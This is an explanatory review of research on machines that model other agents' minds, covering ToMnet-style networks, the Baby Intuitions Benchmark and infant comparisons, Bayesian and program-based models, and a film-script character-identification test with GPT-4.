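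Sequeira and colleagues paired ToMCAT with partners trained by trial and error. In some games they gave it four past episodes with the same kind of partner, and in others they gave it none. Without past episodes, ToMCAT had to model the partner from the first half of the game. The team earned 20 points for each soup it served.

| What the agent's plans took into account | Four past episodes | No past episodes |
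|---|---|---|
| Neither its own role nor its partner | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Its own role | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Its own role and ToMnet's embeddings | 1.18 | 0.63 |

With past episodes, information about the partner helped a lot, although two agents that had trained together served 2.10 soups. Without past episodes, there was no sign that the embeddings helped. The drop from 0.71 to 0.63 is within the margin of error, so they may have done no harm either. This is hard to reconcile with Sequeira and colleagues' conclusion that such inferences are especially important when the agent has no prior information about its partner.

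Sequeira and colleagues offer a good explanation for the result. During training, ToMCAT always had four past episodes, so it never learned what to do with fewer. In the early ToMnet experiments, the number varied and was sometimes zero. A network apparently needs training with little information about agents if it is to handle unfamiliar ones. Sequeira and colleagues recommend varying the number of past episodes and training on more varied pairs of agents. The partners they call "unknown" in the second condition were the same trained agents whose games had supplied the training data. ToMCAT started the game without a record of its partner, but it had not been tested with a new partner.

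## Must knowledge of how agents act be built in?

Researchers already disagreed before ToMnet about whether to build assumptions about how agents behave into a machine, as inverse planning does, or have the machine learn them.

Lake and colleagues call the early understanding of other people's goals and beliefs part of children's "start-up software". They use Frostbite, a video game in which the player builds an igloo while avoiding birds, to illustrate how this understanding speeds up learning. Someone who watches an expert play for a few minutes will see the expert dodge the birds and conclude that birds are dangerous, without losing a life to one. To draw this conclusion, the watcher has to assume that the expert wants to do well and knows what to avoid.

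A machine might instead learn a list of cues, for example that an agent who blocks another agent's path is unfriendly. Lake and colleagues think such a list would soon become unmanageable. Suppose one agent stops another from reaching a box. If the box contains something harmful that the second agent doesn't know about, the first agent is protecting the second. If the second agent knows and wants the contents anyway, the first is being paternalistic. The list needs a new exception for each case, but an observer who considers what both agents want and believe can interpret all of them.

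Lake and colleagues' own program for recognising handwritten characters also relied on learning to learn. It learned from earlier characters how much different people's versions of the same character tend to vary. After training on only five alphabets, it could recognise a new character from one example about as well as people, with an error rate of around 4%. The best neural networks with the same training had an error rate of 23%.

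Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, reply that machines should acquire such knowledge on their own. They agree that fast learning needs rich internal models, including models of other people's mental states. Lake and colleagues don't insist that such models are innate, so the two groups disagree mainly about how much engineers should supply.

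Botvinick and colleagues point out that physics and psychology are unusual because engineers can copy models from mature sciences. Nobody could write down a comparable model of Japanese cuisine or ice skating. They also argue that the small amount of data the handwriting program needs is misleading. Its designers told it that people write characters in strokes, which they knew from reading and writing for most of their lives. If we count a network's earlier training, we should also count the designers' "pretraining". This is a fair point about how to compare training data, but it doesn't show which approach produces more accurate expectations.

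Botvinick and colleagues also suggest meta-learning as a way to give a machine prior knowledge without writing it by hand. Two of them, Rabinowitz and Botvinick, tried this with ToMnet the following year.

### A test based on infant experiments

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic, Lake and colleagues, 2021) turned the classic infant experiments into a test for machines. Each episode consists of nine short animations of simple shapes moving around a grid. The first eight, the familiarization trials, show how an agent behaves. The ninth, the test trial, comes in two versions, one of which fits the earlier behaviour better. A machine gets the pair right if its surprise is higher for the version that fits worse. For the networks that Gandhi and colleagues tested, surprise is the network's largest error in predicting what happens next. Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right.

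There are five kinds of task:

- **Preference.** As in Woodward's experiment with the bear and the ball, two objects swap places after an agent has repeatedly gone to the same one. It should be surprising if the agent now goes to the old place for the other object.
- **Several agents.** An agent keeps choosing one object. It should be more surprising if this agent switches to the other object than if a newcomer chooses it.
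- **Blocked goals.** It should be less surprising that an agent goes to the other object if barriers now surround its favourite.
- **Efficiency.** An agent walks around a barrier to reach an object. Once the barrier has gone or moved, it should be surprising if the agent still takes the old detour, unless it was already making pointless detours before.
- **Instrumental acts.** An agent fetches a key to remove a barrier around an object. It should be surprising if the agent fetches the key when the barrier isn't in the way.

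In most tasks, the surprising version looks more like the familiarization trials than the expected version does, so a machine that only compares appearances will tend to choose wrongly.

The benchmark comes with 28,000 training episodes, and all of them end as expected. They are simpler than the test episodes and differ from them in kind. In some, an agent walks to a single object. In others, it chooses consistently between two objects right beside it. To pass the preference task, a network has to combine what it learned from both kinds of episode. This is a harder kind of generalization than ToMnet faced with new agents.

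Gandhi and colleagues trained three networks modelled on ToMnet. Two predicted the agent's next move, and one of these ignored the order of events within each familiarization trial. The third predicted the next frame of the video. The table shows the percentage of pairs each network got right.

| Task | Moves, order ignored | Moves, in order | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
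| Several agents | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Blocked goals | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Efficiency: familiar detour | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 |
| Efficiency: detour of equal duration | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| Efficiency: agent inefficient from the start | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| Key: no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Key: irrelevant barrier | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| Key: barrier sometimes blocks | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

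The networks were good at finding short routes but bad at inferring preferences. In about 70% of the preference trials, the two networks that took account of order predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before. The other network did worse than guessing because it had learned that agents prefer places.

Some of the better scores also have simple explanations. A network that always predicts the agent will go straight to the object does well when there is no barrier, and badly when the agent sometimes needs the key. The networks did fairly well on blocked goals, but they may only have learned that agents go to objects and can't pass through barriers, which is enough to predict where the agent will go when only one object is within reach.

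The networks had plenty of evidence about each agent's preference. An agent that has chosen the same object all eight times is like the consistent agents in the earlier calculation, for which one observation was nearly enough. The fault was in the networks' prior, which lacked the right expectation about what stays the same from one trial to the next.

### Do infants pass?

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed 11-month-olds episodes from the benchmark over video calls, while the parents kept their eyes closed. They treated efficient and inefficient agents as separate tasks, which brought the total to six. The main experiment included 58 infants, 47 to 49 of whom contributed to each task.

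The infants looked significantly longer at the surprising version in only two of the six tasks. They expected agents to prefer objects rather than places (p = .049) and efficient agents to remain efficient (p = .008). A smaller first experiment with only these two tasks had found the same. Looking times did not differ significantly in the other four. When a newcomer appeared, infants tended to look longer at the version that was supposed to be less surprising, perhaps because the newcomer caught their attention. Stojnić and colleagues also suggest that the infants may not have understood what the key did, and that changes in the layout of the barriers may have made a test trial look like a different place.

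The "right" answers in the benchmark therefore come from its designers' reading of earlier experiments, and infants don't reliably give them when they watch these animations. Infants may still have the knowledge, since earlier studies with real hands and toys found some of it. But a machine that gets nearly every pair right isn't matching infants' performance on the same test. The measures also differ, because a machine gets a score for each pair while the infant results are average looking times across a group.

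Infants and networks differed most clearly on preferences, where the infants expected the agent to go to the same object and the networks expected it to go to the same place or had no clear expectation. Stojnić and colleagues also calculated how far each network's surprise was from the infants' looking times across all six tasks. Every network was further from the infants (0.30 to 0.49) than an imaginary observer that was equally surprised by both versions of each task (0.14). But the infants' looking times differed little between versions on average, so an observer with no expectations would be close to them.

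Their conclusion about inefficient agents is less convincing. They say that infants, unlike the networks, expect even these agents to act efficiently in a new environment. But the infants did not look significantly longer when such an agent took another detour (p = .119). They rely on this result not differing significantly from the one for efficient agents, which is weak evidence that the infants had the expectation.

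The infants watched eight familiarization trials per task, while the networks trained on thousands of episodes. But the infants had also been watching people for 11 months, so their success on two tasks could reflect either built-in knowledge or learning.

### A model with the knowledge written in

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) presents HBToM, a model that got between 95% and 99.7% of the pairs right in every task. HBToM uses inverse planning and gives each agent two lasting traits, a preference, which is a set of probabilities that it will choose each object, and an efficiency, β. Once an agent has a goal, it chooses actions by the noisy rule from the café example, with β in place of 1/κ. Only the length of the trip matters, since the reward is the same by any route. A step directly away from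 the goal object makes the trip two steps longer than a step towards it, so if β is 1, the agent is about seven times as likely to step towards the object as away from it. If β is 0, it moves at random.

The model starts with a prior for both traits and updates it after each trial. Preferences follow the same formula as the five actions, with objects in place of actions. Suppose there are two objects and the prior counts as one imaginary earlier choice of each. After an agent has chosen the same object eight times, the probability that it does so again is 9/10, while for a new agent it is still 1/2. The calculation doesn't use the object's location, so the model can't treat a preference for an object as a preference for a place.

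The other tasks are also easy with the right assumptions. If barriers surround an object, the model removes that object from the agent's options and rescales the remaining probabilities. The planner is given that the key removes the barrier and that every move carries a penalty, so it predicts that an agent will fetch the key only when the barrier is in the way. If an agent keeps wandering, the model lowers its estimate of β and assigns a higher probability to another detour.

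To score a test trial, HBToM measures how much the trial changes its estimate of the agent's goal, how much it changes its estimate of the agent's efficiency, and how improbable the agent's movements were. It converts each measure into a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiplies the three, so one very low value makes the whole trial implausible.

The researchers built in much of the model's knowledge of how agents act. They wrote the rules of the grid, the penalty for each move, the planner and the priors. They also gave the model the positions of the agents and objects, although they report that a version that worked these out from 3D scenes did about as well. They accept that such models take more work to design, and are harder to design for realistic environments with more complex goals.

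Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, refuse to compare their results with HBToM's. They object to its strong assumptions and to its special measure of surprise, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned the conversion from surprise to plausibility on artificial data resembling the test episodes. The networks' training data contained no such examples of surprising behaviour. This is a good reason not to treat the comparison as fair, but the tuning probably can't explain most of the 50-point gap on preferences.

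A more important limitation for few-shot learning is that HBToM doesn't learn what agents are like in general. Over eight trials it learns what one agent prefers, but unlike the model of marbles and bags, it doesn't use this to improve its prior for the next agent, so its prior would be the same after 10,000 agents as it was before the first.

### Better networks

Later networks narrowed the gap, though unevenly. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold) used a video transformer, a network that can relate any frame in a sequence to any other. Bortoletto and colleagues built IRENE, which also uses a transformer but takes in a description of each frame instead of the picture. The description lists the type, colour, shape and position of every agent and object, and where they are relative to each other.

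| Task | Video transformer | IRENE | HBToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Several agents | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Blocked goals | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficiency: familiar detour | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
| Efficiency: detour of equal duration | 99.7 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| Efficiency: agent inefficient from the start | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| Key: no barrier | 97.9 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
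| Key: irrelevant barrier | 91.9 | 52.4 | 97.0 |
| Key: barrier sometimes blocks | 64.2 | 83.5 | 99.7 |

The video transformer could recognise preferences but not attach them to particular agents. Hein and Diepold found that it tended to exploit quirks of the training data. IRENE shows the opposite pattern, which is odd because an observer who can't tell what an agent prefers shouldn't be able to tell whose preference it is. When Bortoletto and colleagues gave IRENE only the relations between neighbouring things, it scored 98% on the task with several agents but only 32% on familiar detours. A network with a good understanding of agents seems unlikely to produce both scores, so the 98% may have come from some regularity that has little to do with preferences.

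In their most useful experiment for this dispute, they trained IRENE on every combination of the four kinds of training episode. It needed both the episodes with preferences and the ones in which one agent replaces another, even though neither kind contained the test problem. Leaving out either kind lowered its score on the task with several agents by 19 to 26 points, to near chance.

More training didn't always help. Leaving out the episodes with keys raised the score on instrumental acts from 71.5% to 80.4%. A network trained without those episodes will predict that the agent goes straight to the object, which is right in most versions of that task, so it can get a higher average score despite having learned less.

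*An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) added eight tasks in which agents interact. In one pair of tasks, a second agent moves the first agent's goal to a different room, and the first agent either sees this or doesn't. It should then search where it last saw the goal. In another pair, one agent removes an obstacle for a second agent, which should then approach the helper rather than a bystander. Li and colleagues' transformer beat earlier learned networks on the original benchmark but fell short on the new tasks. They did not run HBToM on the new tasks because it predicts the movements of only one agent and requires knowledge specific to each task. Botvinick and colleagues had predicted this problem for hand-built models, although here the new tasks differed only slightly from the old ones.

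All these networks are small by current standards and learned only from animations of this kind, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

### Routines written as programs

A newer approach takes its prior from a language model. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, start from the observation that a lot of everyday behaviour is routine. A driver who sees someone step onto a crossing can predict that they will walk to the other side without knowing where they are going or what they believe. The researchers' system, ROTE, looks for a short computer program that would produce the behaviour it has seen. It works as follows:

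1. Give a language model the agent's actions so far and what the agent could observe.
2. Have it write many short Python programs that could have produced those actions.
3. Run each program on the same observations and compare its choices with what the agent did.
4. Weight the programs by Bayes' rule. When there are few programs to start with, replacing the unlikely ones with new ones also helps.
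5. Run the likeliest programs on the present situation and combine their predictions according to their weights.

Each program always chooses a single action, but real agents are less regular, so ROTE allows for some error. It gives the program's choice a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other actions. With six possible actions and an ε of 0.1, the program's choice gets 90% and each of the others gets 2%, so each wrong prediction makes a program 45 times less likely relative to one that predicted correctly. If two programs start out equally likely and their predictions differ on only one of ten actions, the one that got that action right has a final probability of about 98%.

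In one example, a robot walks to a room and picks up a toy. It could be following a program that tidies toys into the bedroom or one that puts them on chairs in the living room, and both remain likely. When the robot puts the toy on a chair, ROTE gives most of the weight to the second program and predicts that the robot will put the next toy on a chair too.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in Construction, a grid world with coloured blocks, and Partnr, a simulated household in which an assistant does chores. In Construction, the agents followed ten hand-written routines, such as patrolling the grid or finding all the green blocks. In Partnr, language models controlled the agents, and the systems had to predict which of 19 high-level tools an agent would use next. The main competitors were:

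- behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy actions from examples. In Construction it used a ToMnet-style network trained on 900 recorded runs.
- AutoToM, in which a language model proposes what an agent might believe and want, and inverse planning then finds the likeliest action.
- a language model that simply predicts the next action.

ROTE was more accurate than all three in both environments, with gains of up to 50%. The advantage was statistically significant for predicting a single action and, in Construction, for predicting ten in a row. ROTE also did best at predicting an agent's next ten actions in a new grid after observing it for 20 steps in another, although ROTE's accuracy fell. Writing programs made ROTE slower than behaviour cloning for a single prediction, but once the programs were written, it could make further predictions very quickly. The language models in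 this comparison had at most 16 billion parameters, so a stronger one might change the ranking.

Ten people then acted out the ten routines in Construction, and 25 others watched 20 steps and predicted the next five. Jha and colleagues say ROTE predicted people's behaviour as accurately as these human judges did. A similar comparison on the scripted agents found no significant difference between ROTE and people (p = .31 for one step and .17 for several), but with so few judges, that doesn't establish that they are equally accurate. Accuracy also differed by pattern, with ROTE doing better on repetitive ones such as moving in an L-shape, and people doing much better at recognising that somebody was patrolling clockwise or collecting all the pink blocks in a corner.

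The human data also suit the method, because the researchers told the players which routines to follow. When the researchers compared different restrictions on the programs, the strictest format worked as well as any for the scripted agents, but a looser one worked better for people. The strictest format also did significantly worse in the simulated household, where agents had to search for things they couldn't see.

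ROTE predicts actions and doesn't have to represent beliefs or desires. Jha and colleagues say that if a belief is just a disposition to act, then inferring a program amounts to inferring beliefs, but they haven't tested whether the programs match how people understand each other. In some cases, there may be little difference between predicting actions and representing beliefs. A program that stores where it last saw a ball and goes there would correctly predict Sally's search, whether or not anybody calls the stored location a belief. But a program that always goes to the basket would make the same prediction, and would be wrong if Sally had watched Anne move the ball.

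### Where a useful prior can come from

HBToM shows that a few general assumptions about goals and effort are enough for the benchmark's original tasks, provided someone also describes the world the agents act in. It doesn't show that a machine couldn't learn these assumptions. ToMnet learned something similar from agents that behaved efficiently, and IRENE's results suggest that having the right mix of training episodes matters more than how closely they resemble the test. The networks' failures are good evidence that 28,000 simple episodes did not give them the right prior, but weak evidence about whether richer experience would.

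ROTE's prior is partly built in and partly learned. Its designers designed it to look for short, regular programs, but a language model suggests the programs it considers. People have written a great deal about tidying up, and probably also about programming robots to do it, so the model can suggest that a robot is tidying up. Botvinick and colleagues' point about the designers' own experience applies here on a larger scale, since the model has learned from what millions of people have written. This is an easy way to get expectations about common routines, but it is likely to work less well for people whose habits others rarely write about.

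An engineer can therefore write a good prior by hand, train a network to acquire one, or take one from a language model. The evidence so far favours writing it by hand when the world is simple enough to describe, because a few observations of an agent then reveal a lot about it. Nobody has a complete description of how real people act, so some learning from observations of other people seems unavoidable. The benchmark can't measure how much such learning helps, because it always gives eight familiarization trials and nearly all of its agents are consistent. A better test would vary the number of observations of each agent and how much the agents differ from one another.

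## Can machines understand new film characters from earlier scenes?

Yu and colleagues built ToM-in-AMC, a test whose characters are closer to real people than shapes on a grid are. It includes thousands of other characters to learn from. The first version, from 2022, tested small networks the researchers had trained for the task. The version they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 added two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

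### How a film becomes a task

Yu and colleagues collected 1,007 film scripts from an online archive and used 807 for meta-training, 100 as a development set and 100 for meta-testing. A program cuts each script into scenes and picks the characters with the most lines, up to five per film. For the first three fifths of the script, the system is given the speakers' names along with their lines. In the rest, labels such as P0 and P1 replace the main characters' names, and the system has to match each label to a character, as in TVShowGuess.

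Each main character in a scene counts as one instance. On average, a film in the development set has 45 scenes to learn from and 29 in which to guess the characters, and a character appears in about 19 of the 45 learning scenes. This is far less material per character than the novel-length records in TVShowGuess, though one instance can contain many lines.

Each task is a film rather than a person, so the system is given about four new characters at once and only has to tell them apart. This can be easier than predicting what any of them will do. If only one of the four is ever rude, an observer can identify him from a rude remark even if they couldn't have predicted it.

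In one scene from *Ghost Ship*, Greer sits muttering in a large aquarium tank while two speakers, P0 and P1, watch him through the glass. The candidates for P0 and P1 are Epps, Greer, Dodge and Murphy. The narration names Greer, so he is neither speaker. P0 lists what Greer has done, including killing Dodge, and adds that he would have killed P1 too. That leaves Epps and Murphy, so a reader can then guess which is which with an even chance of being right, without knowing anything about either of them.

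To do better, a reader has to remember whom Greer attacked or know how the two characters differ. The characters then discuss the ship's former crew, who fought among themselves. P0 blames greed for gold, while P1 suspects there was more to it. P0 is Murphy and P1 is Epps, but the person who judged this scene in the human study got it wrong.

Some items can't be solved by understanding the characters. In a scene from *South Park*, a boy called the Mole tells Stan and Kyle to keep watch and make a noise like a dying giraffe if any guards come. One of them asks what a dying giraffe sounds like, but either boy could have said it. The third speaker is easy to identify because the Mole calls him Cartman.

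### How the systems guess

The small networks all start with Longformer, the language model that Sang and colleagues used. It reads a scene and represents each speaker as a list of numbers, based on the words in that speaker's lines and their context. Meta-training adjusts the network so that these lists help it recognise the same character in other scenes.

The prototypical network averages a character's lists over the scenes it has to learn from, and the result is the character's prototype. If e(k, s) is the list for character k in scene s, and k appears in n of the scenes, then

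prototype of k = [e(k, 1) + e(k, 2) + … + e(k, n)] / n

To identify an unnamed speaker, the network measures the angle between the speaker's list and each character's prototype, and picks the character with the smallest angle. The network's weights stay the same from film to film. Like the averages in ToMCAT, a prototype doesn't show how many scenes went into it.

LEOPARD adapts its weights to each film by training briefly on the film's early scenes before it makes predictions. It extends an earlier method that learns starting weights that need only a few training steps to adapt to a new task. Because the number of main characters varies between films, LEOPARD also learns to use a few scenes with each character to generate starting weights for recognising that character.

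The researchers used in-context learning with GPT-4 instead of training it on the 807 films. With this method, a language model uses examples in its input without any change to its trained weights. The input contained 10 or 20 early scenes from the film with the correct answers, followed by the scene to be guessed.

Yu and colleagues group these methods into two settings. In the transductive setting, a system compares the new scene with the earlier ones. In the inductive setting, it first builds a model or a description of each character and then guesses from that. Similarly, someone trying to identify which of four colleagues wrote an anonymous note could compare it with notes they have signed (transductive), or could first write down what he knows about each colleague and then work only from those descriptions (inductive). The researchers count the prototypical network and in-context learning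 as transductive, and LEOPARD as inductive. The distinction isn't sharp, because a prototype is also a kind of summary of a character.

Their own method, ToMPro (short for "ToM prompting"), is inductive and uses GPT-4 to write the descriptions:

1. Show GPT-4 a scene with the characters' names, and ask for a character's emotions, beliefs, desires and intentions in that scene.
2. Show it the scene again with the existing personality descriptions of the characters, and ask it to revise them.
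3. Do the same for the next scene, and so on.
4. For a scene with unnamed speakers, list the candidates with their latest descriptions and ask who is who.

If Sₜ is the scene at step t, Pₜ the personality descriptions and Iₜ the other four parts, then

Pₜ = f(Sₜ, Pₜ₋₁)

Iₜ = g(Sₜ)

The personality description builds up over the film, while the other four parts start afresh with every scene. This follows the distinction between traits and mental states fairly closely, except that some desires last for years. The prompt also instructs GPT-4 not to change a personality description too easily because of one scene. This is equivalent to a firm prior in the five-action example, but the prompt describes it only in words, so nobody knows how firm a prior GPT-4 applies.

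The researchers had GPT-4 describe the personalities of everyone in a scene together, because descriptions written one at a time came out too similar. They tuned the wording of their prompts on TVShowGuess to avoid fitting it to the films.

### The scores

The table gives the results on the development set. Yu and colleagues tested people and the GPT models on 11 of the 100 films, and the small networks on all 100.

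| System | Setting | Films | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 11 | 88.0% |
| GPT-4 with ToMPro | Inductive | 11 | 68.2% |
| GPT-4 with 20 example scenes | Transductive | 11 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4 with 10 example scenes | Transductive | 11 | 63.8% |
| GPT-3.5 with ToMPro | Inductive | 11 | 60.3% |
| LEOPARD | Inductive | 100 | 59.4% |
| Prototypical network | Transductive | 100 | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5 with 10 example scenes | Transductive | 11 | 54.9% |
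| Prototypical network trained on TVShowGuess | Transductive | 100 | 45.9% |
| Always naming the most common character | – | 100 | 34.9% |
| Random guessing | – | 100 | 22.1% |

The 20-point gap between people and GPT-4 is much too large to be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-4's two best scores, from ToMPro and in-context learning, could be. ToMPro's lead of 0.4 points amounts to about two correct answers across the 569 instances in the 11 films. The difference between the two methods also varied widely by film. On *King Kong*, ToMPro scored 61% and in-context learning 49%, while on the thriller *Very Bad Things* they scored 54% and 70%. A different choice of 11 films could easily have put in-context learning ahead.

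On the test films, the small networks scored slightly lower than on the development films, with LEOPARD at 58.6% and the prototypical network at 53.2%. ToMPro scored 66.9% on a sample of nine test films. There is no human score for those films.

The two versions of the prototypical network provide the most direct evidence on whether experience of other people helps an observer understand a new character. Given the same early scenes, the version trained on films, with their 3,063 main characters, scored almost ten points higher than the version trained on the few characters of TVShowGuess. This fits the idea that knowing more characters helps. But film scripts differ from those of television comedies, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to film scripts. Training the same network on 50, 200 and 800 films would separate the two explanations much better.

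GPT-4's score doesn't provide this kind of evidence, because its examples all come from the film it is being tested on, not from the 807 meta-training films. Its general knowledge of people comes from its original training, which Yu and colleagues could neither inspect nor vary. So ToM-in-AMC tests how well language models learn about characters from a limited record, but it can't show how much that ability depends on experience with other characters.

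### Did the descriptions help?

Yu and colleagues removed ToMPro's five parts one at a time to see what each contributed. Accuracy fell every time, most without desires or intentions and least without emotions.

The researchers take this as confirmation that the task requires a broad understanding of characters' minds, but their own reading of GPT-4's descriptions makes that doubtful. They found GPT-4 good at describing emotions, but judged most of the desires it wrote to be bad, because a character's real desires usually become clear only over a series of events. Yet the desires were among the most useful parts of the descriptions, while the emotions were the least useful.

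One likely reason is that the descriptions also contain events. Yu and colleagues observe that GPT-4 tends to mention what happened in a scene as evidence for what a character wants or believes. So even a poor account of a character's desires can help with the guess if it mentions that he has just been injured or is looking for his brother. Emotions may help little because a character who is frightened in one scene may be laughing in the next.

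ToMPro's score of 68.2% also depends on updating the descriptions as the film goes on. When the researchers stopped the updates after the first three fifths, the score fell to 61.8%. The lower score better measures what GPT-4 could do with the early scenes alone, and it is below the score for 10 example scenes.

ToMPro did have an advantage in crowded scenes. The table compares accuracy by the number of main characters speaking.

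| System | One or two speakers | Three or more |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4 with ToMPro | 70.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4 with example scenes | 72.0% | 57.7% |
| LEOPARD | 63.1% | 48.6% |
| Prototypical network | 56.0% | 47.7% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that ToMPro relies less on shortcuts, such as where a character usually appears. This is plausible because such shortcuts work best when there are few people to tell apart. But in-context learning outperformed ToMPro in the easier scenes, by seven points when there was only one speaker. Earlier scenes seem to contain useful clues that the descriptions leave out.

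GPT-4's description of Tank, the crew's technical expert in *The Matrix*, shows how a description can go wrong. In one very short scene, Tank reaches towards a screen and shouts "No!" The description had already mentioned some potential as a leader, and after this scene it began with his "innate leadership potential". The mistake carried over into every later version because each revision starts from the one before. By a later scene, Tank was described as commanding his team, with no mention of technical skill.

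In that later scene, three people discuss a captured friend. One of them explains how the enemy is breaking into the friend's mind, types commands into a machine and interprets the waves on its monitor. Anyone who knew that Tank was the technician would probably identify him as this speaker. GPT-4 picked Neo and also misidentified the other two speakers.

A single shout is very weak evidence of leadership. People also infer strangers' traits from one act, but ToMPro has the further problem that its descriptions don't record how much evidence supports each statement. A guess based on one word therefore looks as well supported as a conclusion from twenty scenes.

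Even accurate descriptions often failed to lead to the right answer. Yu and colleagues explain that descriptions of beliefs and intentions tend to cover details of the last scene, which may be irrelevant to the next. A person can usually see that a man who lied to his boss and a man who hid a letter from his wife might be the same man, but GPT-4 was bad at making such connections.

### What GPT-4 already knew about the films

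These films are well known, and GPT-4 had learned a lot about them in training. When Yu and colleagues gave it the characters' original names to choose from, but no earlier scenes or descriptions, it got 69.2% right. That is slightly above its best score in the main experiment, where it was given much of the film but with the names changed. A high score with the original names would therefore have shown little about few-shot learning.

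The researchers therefore renamed the main characters in all their main experiments with GPT models. They used a program to guess whether each name was male, female or neither, then replaced it with a common name of the same kind. In *The Matrix*, Trinity became Mary, and Morpheus, Neo and Tank became Alex, Jordan and Taylor. They also removed the film's title from the prompts with example scenes. GPT-4's in-context accuracy was much lower with the new names than with the original ones.

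Replacing the characters' names doesn't hide the films very well. The scenes from *The Matrix* still mention Cypher, Zion and the agents. In a scene from *The Avengers*, a security guard tells "Alex" that he was big and green when he crashed through the ceiling. A model that has learned about these films could recognise them from such details, and then work out that Mary is Trinity and Alex is the Hulk.

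There is also evidence that replacing characters' names with ordinary English ones is a weak way to hide who they are. Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Beyond Math*, gave three language models short passages from series, films and novels and asked which work each came from. The models did worse when the new names came from another culture, such as Jie Zhang for Sheldon, than when they came from the same culture. Jiang and Ferraro call the name replacement that Yu and colleagues used "naive".

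When the characters in TVShowGuess were given names from another culture, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 32.0%. LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 fell from about 61% to 32% and 30%, respectively. These drops probably exaggerate how much of the original scores came from memorised scripts. Nobody can identify a character called Jie Zhang without knowing what that character is like, and the models had only brief descriptions to learn from, which made little difference to their accuracy. ToM-in-AMC is better designed in this respect because it also uses the new names in the early scenes, so a system can learn what a character is like before having to identify them.

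Models that process video depend on names too. In *Multimodal Conversation Structure Understanding* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had to recognise who was speaking in clips from television series. Its score dropped by 65 points when random letters replaced the characters' names.

To check the descriptions further, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 write a paragraph about each character from memory, using the real name and the film's title. GPT-4 then guessed from these paragraphs under the new names and scored 67.4%. In another check, it wrote the usual ToMPro descriptions from scenes with the original names and scored 70.7%, only 2.5 points more than with the new names.

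The researchers find the first result encouraging because the remembered paragraphs often revealed later events and still led to no better scores than ToMPro's descriptions. But the scores in these checks are hard to tell apart. GPT-4 got between 67% and 71% with original names and no history, with 20 example scenes, with its own descriptions and with descriptions from memory. It may have recognised many of the films each time, or something other than knowledge of the characters may have limited its scores, such as difficulty following who is talking to whom.

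The new names also give a clue about gender. Most of the main characters are men, so a film may have only one woman among its candidates, and the word "her" in the narration then identifies her. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that the female characters can always be identified without earlier scenes. However, GPT-4 failed to do this in the scene about the captured friend. The narration refers to one speaker as "her" and Mary is the only woman on the list, but GPT-4 answered that the speaker was Taylor.

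### How good a comparison is the human score?

The human score comes from two raters who had not seen the 11 films. Each judged about half of the 335 scenes, so no scene has two answers to compare. One rater got 87% right and the other 90%. Accuracy was lowest on *Ghost Ship*, at 78%, and highest on the two spy films, at 98%. The raters' similar scores are reassuring, but two people are too few to show how much people differ at this task.

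The raters also had more evidence than GPT-4. Their instructions were to read all of the script up to each scene before judging it. By the end of an average film, they would have read more than 70 scenes, while GPT-4 had 10 or 20 for in-context learning. Going from 10 to 20 raised its accuracy by four points, so it might have done better with the rest. ToMPro's descriptions drew on much more of the film, but GPT-4 had to guess from the descriptions alone. The 20-point gap therefore reflects a difference in evidence as well as any difference in ability, and we can't tell how much is due to each.

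Three fifths of a two-hour film is 72 minutes, which is too long for a first impression. Yu and colleagues justify this length by pointing out that scripts usually introduce the main characters within the first ten pages, but that is a better reason to stop after ten pages. They add that screenwriters often describe a character's personality and appearance before the character speaks. A reader may therefore learn directly from the script that somebody is vain or timid, while a viewer, or a stranger in real life, would have to infer it.

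Some of the characters may not have been new to the raters either. At least five of the 11 films continue a series: *Aliens*, *Mission: Impossible II*, *Tomorrow Never Dies*, the *South Park* film and the second *Jurassic Park*. A rater who had not seen *Tomorrow Never Dies* could still have known James Bond from earlier films. These five films supply 249 of the 569 instances.

Yu and colleagues say that 93% of the scenes could be solved only with the help of earlier ones. This figure comes from a question that raters answered after each scene. As worded in the program, the question was whether they had read the script before answering. Since they had been told to read it, a "yes" doesn't show that they needed it. The true figure may still be high, but the comparable figure for TVShowGuess was only 57%.

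The claim that people solve the task by meta-learning also rests on the raters' own accounts. They said they first sorted new characters into familiar types, such as hero and villain. When this wasn't enough, they compared the new characters with ones from other films, such as James Bond with Ethan Hunt of *Mission: Impossible*. A rater who had to decide who sees the ghost of a girl in *Ghost Ship* thought of Epps, because the people who see ghosts in films such as *The Shining* and *The Sixth Sense* tend to be the heroes.

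These reports are believable, and they match how Yu and colleagues think viewers understand Grindelwald. But people often don't know how they reached a judgment, and a comparison that comes to mind may not have affected the answer. It would be more convincing if people who had seen hundreds of films did better on the same scenes than people who had seen very few.

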